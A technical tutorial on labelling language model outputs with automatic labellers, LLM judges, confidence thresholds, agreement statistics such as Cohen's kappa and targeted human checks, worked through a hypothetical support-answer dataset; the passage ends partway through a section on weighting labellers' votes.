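# Labelling language model outputs with automatic labellers, confidence scores and targeted human checks

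## What is being labelled, and how the parts fit together

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by making one prediction after another. Prediction alone does not make it useful. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, after only this first stage of training. Given the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produced the right name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, executive orders and plant breeders' rights. Developers correct such behaviour by training the model further on feedback, meaning judgements of the texts it produces. They also need such judgements to find out whether a new version of a model is better than the old one.

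An output is a text that the model has produced, a label is a judgement attached to an output, and feedback data is a collection of labelled outputs. Developers collect labels because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can tell a good answer from a bad one, even if they couldn't have written the good one. People are slow and expensive, though. Lambert describes a contract for about $500,000, delivered in weekly batches over six weeks, as one of the smaller ones. A model can produce more text in an afternoon than such a contract would cover, so developers have people label a small share of the outputs and programs label the rest. The programs make mistakes, and it is hard to find out how many, and on which outputs, without paying people to read everything.

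### The forms of feedback

The simplest label is a yes or no, such as whether the answer to a sum is correct or whether code passes its tests. A score grades the output on a scale, such as 1 to 5. An error type records what went wrong. *AI-Powered Annotation Pipelines for Stabilizing Large Language Models* (Pathak and Kumar, 2025) has separate categories for changes of meaning between equivalent prompts, factual mistakes and faulty logic. Labels can also apply to part of a text. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators highlighted the passages they liked and disliked, and a model then rewrote the answer accordingly.

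The most common form of labelled output in training is the preference pair, which consists of two outputs for one prompt and a label marking the better one. The label only compares the two outputs, so both may be wrong.

Scores can hold more useful information than a yes or a no. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) compared training on five-point, three-point and binary ratings of toxicity, and found that the five-point ratings reduced toxicity 22% more than the binary ones did. But finer scales can also suggest more precision than the labeller has. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 repeatedly graded a short story out of 100, its scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. The difference between two such scores then has a standard deviation of 6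 or 7, so a five-point lead is very weak evidence that one story is better than another.

A developer can make preference pairs from scores, by matching the highest-rated answer with a lower-rated one, or from correctness labels, by matching a correct solution to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one. The developer can't recover the scores or correctness labels from the pairs alone, because A can be better than B and still be incorrect.

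### How labels change a model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the labels first train a reward model, which assigns a score *r* to any output. The usual link between scores and preference pairs is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking by comparison:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a two-point lead for A gives 0.88. Training adjusts the scores so that the preferences in the data become more probable. The developer then generates new outputs with the language model, scores them with the reward model, and makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

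The formula also shows why a wrong label does harm. How strongly a pair moves the scores is proportional to the probability that the reward model gave to the opposite of the labelled result. Suppose the reward model already correctly scores A two points above B. A correct label then moves the scores with a weight of 0.12, while a label that swaps A and B moves them in the wrong direction with a weight of 0.88, about seven times as much.

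Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model. It replaces *r* with a quantity computed from the language model itself, β log(π(*y*|*x*)/π₀(*y*|*x*)). Here π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to output *y* for prompt *x*, π₀(*y*|*x*) is the same probability under the model it started from, and β is a constant set by the developer. Training increases this quantity for the preferred output relative to the rejected one. A wrong label does the same damage here, but there is no reward model that someone could test first.

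### Two meanings of weak supervision

Weak supervision means training on labels from cheap and unreliable sources. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) includes rules of thumb, existing databases, crowd workers and classifiers built for other tasks among these sources. For language model outputs, the important sources are automatic labellers, which are programs or models that label without a person. A labelling function is a short rule or prompt that votes for a label or abstains. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to label or compare outputs. Automatic labellers produce weak labels, which are known to be wrong some of the time.

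Labelling functions can be wrong very often. Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*, wrote one that prefers the longer of two answers. It voted on 89% of the pairs (its coverage) in a sample of human preferences collected by Anthropic, and its votes matched the human choice 52% of the time, barely better than chance. On a much smaller dataset, MT-Bench, the same rule was right in 70% of its votes. A labeller's accuracy therefore depends on the data as well as the labeller, and its accuracy on one dataset is a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

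Since 2023, a similar phrase, "weak-to-strong generalization", has been used for training strong models on labels from weaker ones. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) did this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* as a stand-in for people supervising future systems more capable than themselves. They measured the performance gap recovered, which is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak supervisor and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels. With a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks, and nearly 80% when training also rewarded confident predictions. Results for reward models were much worse. In the later *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a dataset of chat preferences. Two researchers recovered 0.23 of the gap after seven days of tuning, and a team of AI agents recovered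 0.97 in five days. One of the agents' methods gave a gain no larger than the noise when applied to a production model.

Burns and colleagues class their weak-to-strong problem as a special type of weakly supervised learning, and in both, errors cluster on certain kinds of example instead of spreading evenly. In weak-to-strong research, the supervisor stands for someone who cannot judge the hard cases at all. In ordinary output labelling, however, a person can judge nearly any single output, given time, but there isn't enough money to have people judge them all. People can therefore measure how often the automatic labeller is wrong. The labeller may well also be a stronger model than the one whose outputs it labels.

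### Where the methods come from

The statistical part is older than language models. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) studied errors in patient records. They showed how to estimate each observer's error rate from the pattern of agreement and disagreement among observers, even when nobody knows the patient's true answer.

Programmed labelling dates from the 2010s. In earlier work, called distant supervision, researchers labelled data with a single rule and treated the labels as error-free. *Data Programming* (2016) replaced the single rule with many labelling functions, which could contradict one another or abstain, and a statistical model that resolved their conflicts. Snorkel, software later developed at Stanford, made this practical. In a user study, specialists who wrote labelling functions built models 2.8 times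 faster than by hand labelling, and their models performed on average 45.5% better than models trained on data from seven hours of hand labelling. Most tasks in that project were classification problems, such as deciding whether a sentence from a medical article links a chemical to a disease. Hauptvogel and colleagues later applied programmed labelling to preference pairs, which is much harder.

AI feedback dates from 2022. RLHF typically used tens of thousands of human labels, and *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced those about harmful content with about ten written principles. A language model used a principle to choose the better of two answers to a prompt, and its choices trained the reward model. The labels for helpfulness still came from humans. These results came from a 52-billion-parameter model before GPT-4 was released, so Lambert's claim that training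 on AI-made data only worked once GPT-4-class models arrived is a little too strong for preference data. He makes it in *Lecture 7* of the course that accompanies the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It is uncertain how far AI labels have since replaced human ones, because the mix used for the newest models is not public. Leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, according to the textbook's chapter on synthetic data.

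More recent work combines these methods and adds a rule for dividing the items between models and people. *Hands-On Tutorial* (Artemova, Tsvigun and colleagues, 2024) describes hybrid labelling, in which a model labels the simple items and people label the complex ones, with a confidence threshold separating the two groups.

### Ten thousand answers and a thousand human labels

Suppose a company runs an assistant that answers customers' questions from its product manuals. It has collected 10,000 answers, each with the source document on which the answer should rest, and wants to label every answer as supported or not supported by that document. It has money for 1,000 human labels and divides them like this:

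| Human labels | Selection | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | At random, before any automatic label counts as final | Calibration: comparing the confidence of automatic labels with how often they are right |
| 400 | Targeted at doubtful or costly cases | Correcting labels |
| 300 | At random, once the labels are final | Audit: estimating the error that remains |

A serious alternative is to train only on the company's 1,000 human labels and discard the other 9,000 answers. Hauptvogel and colleagues found that weak labels clearly improved reward models when the human-labelled dataset was small, but that the benefit shrank as that dataset grew.

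One of the answers reads "Your warranty covers water damage for two years." The manual gives a warranty of two years and excludes damage from liquids. The company runs four labelling functions and an LLM judge on the answer. A function that compares numbers finds "two years" in both texts and votes "supported". A function that counts shared words also votes "supported". A third searches the manual for exclusion terms, finds one, and votes "not supported". The fourth checks quotations and abstains because the answer contains none. The judge returns "not supported".

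That makes two votes on each side. A label model, the statistical model that combines the votes, gives more weight to the labellers it estimates to be more accurate. Here it returns "not supported" with a confidence of 0.80. Its weighting may be wrong. The functions for numbers and for shared words both failed because the answer borrows the manual's wording, and a label model that treats correlated errors as independent counts the same mistake twice.

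So the company needs to know how often people agree with labels that have a confidence score near 0.80. If they agreed with only 70% of such labels among the 300 calibration answers, the company should read 0.80 as roughly 0.70. The correction is rough because few of the 300 will have scores near any one value. Suppose the company accepts a label without a human check only if its score is above an acceptance threshold of 0.90. This answer's score is below the threshold, so the company escalates it, using one of the 400 targeted checks. A reviewer reads both texts and confirms "not supported". If the score had been 0.95, the label would have entered the dataset without a human check. If more than 400 answers fall below the threshold, the company has to pass the remainder to a stronger judge, leave them out, or keep their labels and give them less weight.

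Once every answer has its final label or has dropped out, the company draws the audit sample and then starts training. The warranty answer can become the rejected half of a preference pair, with a supported answer to the same question as the preferred half. Training should use each label's origin and confidence along with the label itself. Ratner and colleagues give an example with one accurate source that covers few items and one poor source that covers many. Using the accurate label where there is one and the poor label elsewhere, without recording which source each label came from, produces a training set that is 60.3% correct, barely better than the poor source alone.

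### Correcting labels and measuring their error

A human check can correct a label or help measure how many labels are wrong, but the same check seldom does both well. Suppose 1,000 of the company's 10,000 automatic labels are wrong and the company keeps all the answers. The 300 random calibration labels reveal about 30 of the errors. If the targeting is good and 40% of the 400 targeted answers have wrong labels, reviewers correct another 160. About 810 errors remain, or 8.1% of the labels.

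The targeted checks can't provide that figure. They show an error rate of 40% before correction and 0% afterwards, but neither rate describes the answers that no one has read. The audit of 300 random answers would find about 24 errors, which gives an estimate of 8%, with a 95% interval from roughly 5% to 11%. The audit does very little to clean the data, since correcting those 24 labels leaves about 786 errors in place.

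Published figures do not always distinguish agreement on the cases people checked from the accuracy of the labels as a whole. Pathak and Kumar report that 94% of their automatic labels agreed with human checks, but in their pipeline people check the uncertain, contradictory and high-risk cases, and the paper does not describe a separate random sample. The accuracy of the labels as a whole may therefore be higher or lower than 94%.

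The calibration labels cannot replace the audit either, even though the company also drew them at random, because it used them to set the threshold. A threshold chosen using 300 particular answers does well on them partly by chance. For the same reason, Ratner and colleagues keep a small labelled set for development and a separate, blind set for the final test. If the company changes its threshold after a bad audit, the 300 audited answers become development data, and the company needs a fresh sample to learn whether the change helped.

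## Defining the label and collecting human reference labels

The company's calibration and its audit both treat a person's label as the correct one. That works only if a second person would usually give the same label, and reviewers often disagree about a label like "good answer". One reviewer might mark an answer down for a small factual error that another overlooks because the answer is clear and friendly. Even "supported by the manual" is unclear in some cases. If the manual gives two years of warranty for the machine and one for its battery, reviewers may well disagree about "Your warranty lasts two years."

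### Turning an aim into a question

The usual remedy is to ask about one dimension at a time and define each label in writing. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) did this for factual accuracy in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*. They split language models' answers to 85 questions about misleading information on Japanese social media into 1,913 single claims. Annotators marked a claim "supported" if the evidence backed it at a stated date, "refuted" if the evidence contradicted it, and "not enough information" if it did neither. The date matters because the answers to 46% of the questions can change over time. Annotators worked from the same web pages, drawn from a fixed list of sites, and recorded the passage they relied on. They labelled each claim's importance separately so that an error in a minor claim would count less than an error in the main answer.

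Two more annotators relabelled 50 of the claims, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of them. The two annotators received the passage used for the original label, so this figure does not measure whether they would have found the same evidence themselves. The work cost about $7.50 per claim.

Scores need written criteria too. Sserunjogi, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *Prompt Quality and Pull Request Outcomes*, rated developers' prompts to ChatGPT from 0 to 2 on three dimensions. On "context", a prompt gets one point for identifying the code to change and one for supplying evidence such as an error message. Annotators can apply most of this rule by counting, but the two in this study still disagreed often. That is a good reason to test criteria before paying for labels in bulk.

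A trial can be small. *BiasTrace* (2026), which labelled kinds of reasoning that lead to biased outputs, refined its definitions on 12 examples. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, tried their categories on 150 papers, with an "other" option for papers that did not fit. They then merged near-duplicates and split categories that mixed two questions. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, points out that standards also drift during labelling, because annotators refine their idea of a good answer as they read. If the company settles the battery case after reviewers have labelled 80 answers, they should recheck those 80.

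A "cannot tell" option spares reviewers from guessing, but it also needs a definition. For *PremiseCheck* (2026), two annotators sorted 178 faulty peer-review comments into errors of fact, errors of judgement and unclear cases. They disagreed on 38, and 21 of those involved "unclear". The company could reserve "cannot tell" for answers whose source page is missing or unreadable, and count an answer as "not supported" when the manual doesn't cover the point. Niwa and colleagues are stricter and keep "unclear" only if all three annotators choose it.

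### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose two of the company's staff label the same 100 answers in a pilot, outside the budget of 1,000 labels.

| | Second reviewer: supported | Second reviewer: not supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First reviewer: supported** | 88 | 5 | 93 |
| **First reviewer: not supported** | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| **Total** | 93 | 7 | 100 |

Percentage agreement is the share of items with matching labels, here (88 + 2)/100 = 90%. But two people who each wrote "supported" on 93 answers at random would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

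$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k p_k q_k$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, *p*ₖ and *q*ₖ are the shares of items to which the two reviewers give label *k*, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. In the table, *p*ₑ = 0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.87, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.87)/(1 − 0.87), or about 0.23. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If both reviewers had used each label half the time, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

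The low value reflects a real problem. The purpose of the exercise is to find unsupported answers, and the reviewers flagged seven each but agreed on only two. Kappa can also be very unstable when one label is rare. Sserunjogi and colleagues compared groups of prompts, and human–human kappa went as low as −0.57 in a group of 13. A team should therefore publish the whole table along with kappa, so that readers can see how many cases the value is based on.

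### Human agreement as the standard for a judge

No single kappa threshold suits every label, because some questions are hard for people too. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) examined how models reply when a user disputes their answer. One label recorded whether the model maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its claim. An expert labelled 320 replies, and a second expert labelled 100 of them without seeing any earlier labels. The judge's kappa with the first expert was 0.52, close to the two experts' kappa with each other, which was 0.54. Much of the difficulty lay in judging how far the model had revised its claim. When the researchers merged "maintained" with "modified" and "abandoned" with "replaced", both kappas rose to 0.67.

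However, similar kappas don't show that the judge errs on the same items as people. Where both experts chose the same one of the four labels, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time (85.2% with the merged labels). The lower figure is hard to reconcile with the judge's 70.9% agreement with the first expert across all 320 replies. The experts agreed on 69 of the 100 shared replies, so the judge could have matched the first expert on at most 62 of those 100, and must have done so on at least 75% of the other 220. Either the shared replies were unusually hard for the judge or one of the figures is wrong. In both cases, a team should check how a judge labels the items on which people agree before accepting it.

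A judge's measured agreement also depends on which human labels it is compared with. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four annotators labelled 168 images. The judge's kappa with each of them was between 0.53 and 0.58, within the range for pairs of humans. Its kappa with their majority label was 0.73, higher than any human pair reached, but that comparison favours the judge because a majority vote contains less random error than one person's labels. The sample also had equal numbers of images for each score the judge had given. Weighting the scores back to their real frequencies put the judge slightly below the average human.

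### Automating some dimensions and not others

A judge may be reliable on one dimension and poor on another, so a team can divide the labelling by dimension. Sserunjogi and colleagues compared ChatGPT's scores with settled human labels for 80 prompts, separately for each dimension and for each outcome of the developer's work. "Specificity" is how precisely the prompt states the task, and "verification" is whether it gives a way to check the result. The table shows who labelled the remaining prompts and gives the weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that treats 1 versus 2 as a smaller disagreement than 0 versus 2.

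| Outcome | Context | Specificity | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code adopted (27 prompts) | 0.43, people | 0.05, people | 0.07, people |
| Code written but not adopted (16) | 0.31, people | 0.28, people | 0.67, ChatGPT |
| Proposed change closed (13) | 0.54, people | 0.58, ChatGPT | −0.02, people |
| No code written (24) | 0.62, people | 0.44, ChatGPT | −0.08, people |

People still labelled all of "context", even where its kappa was high, because ChatGPT scored it 0.45 points lower than people did on average. Kappa can be acceptable when a judge consistently scores too high or too low. The decision on the specificity of closed changes is less convincing, because the two annotators' kappa for this group was −0.57 before they discussed their labels, and 13 prompts are too few to show that ChatGPT's match with the settled labels was more than chance.

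Some dimensions may not be worth labelling. *BiasTrace* dropped two labels whose kappa stayed below 0.3. It also chose its judge and prompt using 21 examples and tested them on 86 others.

### Tests for replacing annotators

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the comparison with people into a yes-or-no decision. Their test needs at least three annotators and a random sample of 50 to 100 items. It sets one annotator aside and asks, for each item, whether the judge or that annotator agrees better with the remaining annotators. Let *ρ*ᴶ be the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the annotator, and *ρ*ᴴ the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both. The judge beats the annotator if a statistical test shows that

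$$\rho^J > \rho^H - \varepsilon$$

where *ε* is an allowance for the judge's lower cost. The procedure repeats this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests, and the judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

For example, suppose the judge and one annotator tie on 75 of 100 items, the judge does better on 10 and the annotator does better on 15. Then *ρ*ᴶ is 0.85 and *ρ*ᴴ is 0.90. With *ε* = 0.1, the paper's value for crowd workers, the evidence is too weak for the judge to win (*p* ≈ 0.16). With *ε* = 0.2, its value for experts, the judge wins (*p* ≈ 0.002). So a judge can pass while doing somewhat worse than the people it replaces, and the result depends partly on how much label quality a team is willing to give up for cheaper labels.

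Calderon and colleagues tested six models that are now old on ten datasets, and the results varied by dimension. For example, on images of skin lesions, every model that could read images passed the test for colour but struggled with shape.

Crowdsourced datasets often lack a fixed group of annotators who label every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces individual labels instead of whole annotators. The procedure repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each, swaps one for the judge's label, and compares agreement among the three before and after the swap. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa but allows more than two annotators and missing labels. The judge passes if the swap very probably raises disagreement by no more than 10%. For example, if human agreement is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and may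 rise to 0.44, so agreement may fall to 0.56.

Across 18 models and 20 datasets, judges passed the test in 35% of the 201 pairings with a standard prompt and 47% with the best prompt for each. About 100 items were often enough for the test. One dataset of photographs had independently known correct labels, which allowed a check on the test. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

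The test becomes easier to pass as people disagree more, and in simulations even random labels began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, and most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fell below that level. A team with such data would have to make its question more precise before using the test.

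### How large the reference set should be

A reference set is a collection of outputs with human labels, against which a team tests its automatic labels. Its size determines how precisely the team can measure agreement. For an agreement rate *p* on *n* randomly chosen items, the usual 95% interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If the judge agrees with people on 86% of the company's 300 calibration answers, the interval is about plus or minus 4 points, or 82% to 90%. With 100 answers, it would be about plus or minus 7 points. Halving the width takes four times as many labels, so an interval of plus or minus 2 points needs about 1,200 labels.

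Rare labels need far more human-labelled answers. If 7% of answers are unsupported, 300 random answers contain about 21 of them. A judge that catches 15 of the 21 has a catch rate of 71%, with a confidence interval from roughly 50% to 86%, which is too wide to be very useful. Measuring that rate to within 10 points takes about 80 unsupported answers, which means labelling more than 1,100 random answers. Researchers can use fewer human labels by sampling extra answers from the group the judge flags, then weighting the results to match the real proportions of flagged and unflagged answers.

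These intervals cover only the luck of the draw. They don't allow for human labels that are themselves wrong.

### Whether reviewers should see the machine's label

Showing reviewers a suggested label can shift their own labels towards it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators. Five people labelled each quotation from community conversations about COVID-19 and vaccines, either unaided or with suggestions from GPT-4. The majority label overlapped with GPT-4's label 40% of the time without suggestions and 81% to 87% of the time with them. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. The suggestions did not save time, though the assisted groups also had an extra question to answer.

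Showing annotators the judge's suggestions can badly distort a test of the judge. The researchers scored GPT-4 with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of its labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from people working unaided and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, although its own labels were the same in both cases. The task was subjective and the annotators were crowd workers, so experts answering a factual question may be less easily influenced.

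A similar problem arises in factual tasks. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions that supposedly came from an AI. When people had to correct each figure they rejected, they rejected fewer and missed more errors. People who viewed AI favourably also missed more errors, and a bonus for accuracy made no clear difference. Participants caught 82% of typos such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the labelling rules. Everyone saw suggested figures, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without them.

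Several designs try to keep the benefit of model suggestions without the bias. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026) shows reviewers the judge's label but makes them select a label themselves instead of clicking "approve". In *Double Triangle Annotation*, Yi (2026) shows reviewers two conflicting model outputs. Yi argues that this reduces anchoring, the pull of the first answer a person sees, but has not tested the claim. Dietz proposes that people write the criteria before they see any model suggestions, and that the model only find where outputs meet those criteria. This proposal is supported by a prototype but not by an experiment.

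The design in *WhoSaidIt* (2026) is probably the safest for a reference set. Annotators record their own label before seeing the model's, and an expert settles the disagreements. The model caught some cases that people had overlooked. But if the expert rereads only the disagreements, mistakes that the person and the model share stay in the data, and the model's measured accuracy can rise but not fall. A team can limit this by hiding which label came from the model and by also rereading a sample of the agreements.

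The company should therefore collect its 300 calibration labels and 300 audit labels blind. For the 400 targeted checks, it could show reviewers the judge's evidence after they record a label, since these checks are meant to correct mistakes.

Reviewers also need the right tools. People checking code should be able to run it, and people checking facts about the world should be able to search. But the company's reviewers should look only at the manual, because a search might lead them to accept a claim that is true but that the manual doesn't support. Skywork, an AI company, has compared annotation protocols for preference data.

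When reviewers disagree, the team should calculate kappa before anyone discusses the labels, as Sserunjogi and colleagues did. Their annotators then discussed the differences, and a senior researcher decided the remaining cases. Niwa and colleagues resolved 98% of their factuality labels by fixed rules and had two more annotators discuss the rest. Keeping the original labels alongside the final ones takes no extra work and records which answers were hard to label.

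### When human labels are not a gold standard

The first of two serious objections to all of this is that models now label some things better than the people who check them. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that AI annotators with a fact-checking tool matched the correct labels for long factual answers more often than human annotators did. In *M4FC* (2025), crowd workers reviewed details that GPT-4o had extracted from fact-checking articles, and for some kinds of detail they marked more than a tenth as wrong. The researchers then checked the test set against the articles and found that only 0.7% of the labels were wrong. They may have missed some errors because they were correcting GPT-4o's labels rather than labelling from scratch, but probably not enough to account for the difference.

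Reviewers' mistakes can make a good judge look worse than it is. Suppose that, on a yes-or-no label, the judge is right 95% of the time, human reviewers are right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so agreement is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86. The company's 86% could therefore describe a judge that is right 95% of the time, or one that is right 86% of the time and is checked by reviewers who make no mistakes. If the judge and the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, agreement can overstate the judge's accuracy.

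This justifies improving the human labels, but not doing without them. Reviewers make fewer mistakes when they have more time, the source document and a second opinion. Where a test or calculation can determine the label, a team should use that instead of anyone's opinion. The team can also have an expert reread blind the cases where the judge and the reviewers disagree, and count how often the judge was right. If the judge is usually right, the original reviewers are the wrong standard for that label.

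The other objection is that some questions have no single right answer. Two people can read a joke with equal care and differ over whether it is offensive, and a majority vote then discards the smaller group's view. The replacement tests can make this worse. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a judge that followed only the larger of two groups usually passed. They suggest running the test separately within each group, or using a stricter version that also fails a judge whose labels vary less than people's do. A team can also store the share of people who chose each label instead of a single label.

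The reason reviewers disagree often depends on the label. When they disagree about whether a manual supports an answer, usually one of them has missed something or the definition has a gap. Disagreement about tone or offensiveness may reflect real differences of opinion, which more careful labelling won't remove. Which outputs are worth a human check depends partly on whether the disagreement comes from a lack of knowledge or from such differences.

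## Building automatic labellers and combining their votes

Once the company's reviewers agree on what "supported by the manual" means, the company can write programs that apply that definition to the answers nobody will read. Each program will fail on some kinds of answer, but if the programs fail on different answers, their combined vote can be more accurate than any one of them. The pattern of agreement among the programs also helps the company estimate how accurate each one is.

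### Kinds of labeller and what they miss

A text rule searches an output for a pattern, such as a number, a keyword or a phrase. It takes very little computing power and always gives the same result for the same output, but it ignores meaning. Smith, Fries and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models in the Loop*, examined a rule that flags YouTube comments as spam if they contain a variation of "check out". Every comment it flagged was spam, but it found only 45% of the spam. Such a rule would miss a comment like "Please look at my channel", which makes the same request in other words.

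They then replaced the rule with a language model, T0++, and asked it whether each comment contained the words "check out". The model flagged many comments that had a similar meaning but didn't contain those words. It found 58% of the spam, but 24% of the comments it flagged were not spam, including "Love this song makes me wanna dance!"

A developer turns such a question into a labelling function by adding a label map, which assigns a vote or an abstention to each possible reply. If the question is whether a comment asks the reader to do something, "yes" becomes a vote for spam, and "no" becomes an abstention because plenty of spam makes no request. The company could ask whether the manual contains an exclusion that applies to the answer, and map "yes" to "not supported" and "no" to an abstention.

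Smith and colleagues also compared several narrow questions with one direct question by training a classifier on the labels from each. When T0++ answered ten narrow questions about YouTube comments, the resulting classifier was 92% accurate, compared with 59% for the direct question "Is the following comment spam?" and 95% for hand-written rules. On a harder task, deciding whether a text describes two people as married, the narrow questions beat the rules (F1 of 0.63 against 0.38). With the small GPT-3 models of the time, narrow questions often did worse than the direct one. Current models follow long instructions far better than T0++ did, so splitting a definition into questions probably improves accuracy less now, but it still records which part of the definition an output fails.

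An LLM judge with a rubric takes the whole definition at once and returns a label or score. It can handle paraphrase and context, but irrelevant features of the prompt also affect its result. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that judges' scores depend on the order in which the rubric lists the possible scores, and that the favoured position differs between models. Compared with ten judgements in the usual order, averaging ten judgements over balanced orders brought scores closer to human ones in 8 of 12 cases and never made them worse. It mainly helped judges with a strong bias.

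An executable test runs the output and labels it by whether it passes. Code can be run against a set of tests, and the proof checker Lean accepts only valid proofs. These labels are nearly free of error for the property under test but don't cover any other property, so code can pass every test and still fail on an input that no test includes. Most outputs, including the company's answers, contain nothing to run. *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (2026) extends the idea to imperfect tests. A language model writes many small programs to check a layout, and a further step combines their results because any single program may be wrong.

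A developer can turn a reward model's score into a vote by setting a cut-off. The model reproduces the faults of the preferences it learned from, including a bias towards long answers. Reward models and judges also vary widely in quality. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) used 33 of them to pick correct answers to mathematics, science and general knowledge questions, and their success rates differed by up to 37.5 percentage points.

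### Measuring coverage and accuracy

Suppose the company measures each labeller's coverage (the share of outputs on which it votes) and the accuracy of its votes. It uses the 300 answers that people have labelled, of which 21 are unsupported. The table shows the counts for the votes that matter for the warranty answer.

| Labeller and vote | Votes among 21 unsupported answers | Votes among 279 supported answers | Share of these votes that are right |
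|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers match: "supported" | 8 | 200 | 96% |
| Shared words: "supported" | 10 | 223 | 96% |
| Exclusion term: "not supported" | 14 | 6 | 70% |
| LLM judge: "not supported" | 15 | 36 | 29% |

A program that always voted "supported" would be right on 93% of the answers, almost as often as the two functions that vote "supported", which look best in the table. The exclusion function covers only 7% of the answers (20 of 300) but is much more useful, because when it votes, the chance that an answer is unsupported rises from 7% to 70%. The judge agrees with people on 86% of the answers, which is worse than always voting "supported", yet it finds 15 of the 21 unsupported ones. A team should therefore count a labeller's votes separately for each true label, as the table does, instead of relying on one accuracy figure.

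### Why the order of a pair should be random

Teams need to shuffle the order of the answers in each preference pair. If a file lists the preferred answer first in every pair, a judge that always chooses the first answer would score 100%, but shuffling would reduce its score to 50%.

Real judges have this fault to some degree. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) showed three small models 1,120 pairs in both orders. The verdicts were inconsistent between orders for 25% of the pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% with Qwen3-4B and 76% with Llama 3 8B. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four other judges that had to name a winner, and between 24% and 53% of verdicts flipped.

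Stronger models usually show less position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half, and found a gap of 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. But this measure can miss inconsistency, because a judge that wrongly favours the first answer in some pairs and the second in equally many others scores zero. The direction of the bias also varies. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 pairs of summaries, choosing whichever summary came second on 794 and whichever came first on one.

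Shuffling the order of the answers spreads these errors evenly over the dataset but corrects no individual label. To address errors in individual labels, the team can run the judge on each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of judge calls, and keep the verdict only if the same answer wins both times. Otherwise the judge abstains. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found that order mostly affects pairs whose answers are close in quality, so this procedure mainly removes those pairs.

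### Weighting votes by accuracy

A majority vote counts every labeller equally. Bayes' rule gives a better method if the labellers' errors are independent, meaning that, for outputs with the same true label, a mistake by one labeller makes a mistake by another no more likely. The odds of "yes" after seeing all the votes are then

$$\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid \text{votes})}{P(\text{no}\mid \text{votes})} = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}\times\prod_j \frac{P(v_j\mid \text{yes})}{P(v_j\mid \text{no})}$$

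where *v*ⱼ is the vote of labeller *j*. For a labeller with accuracy *a* on both kinds of output, a "yes" vote multiplies the odds by *a*/(1 − *a*), and a "no" vote divides them by the same number.

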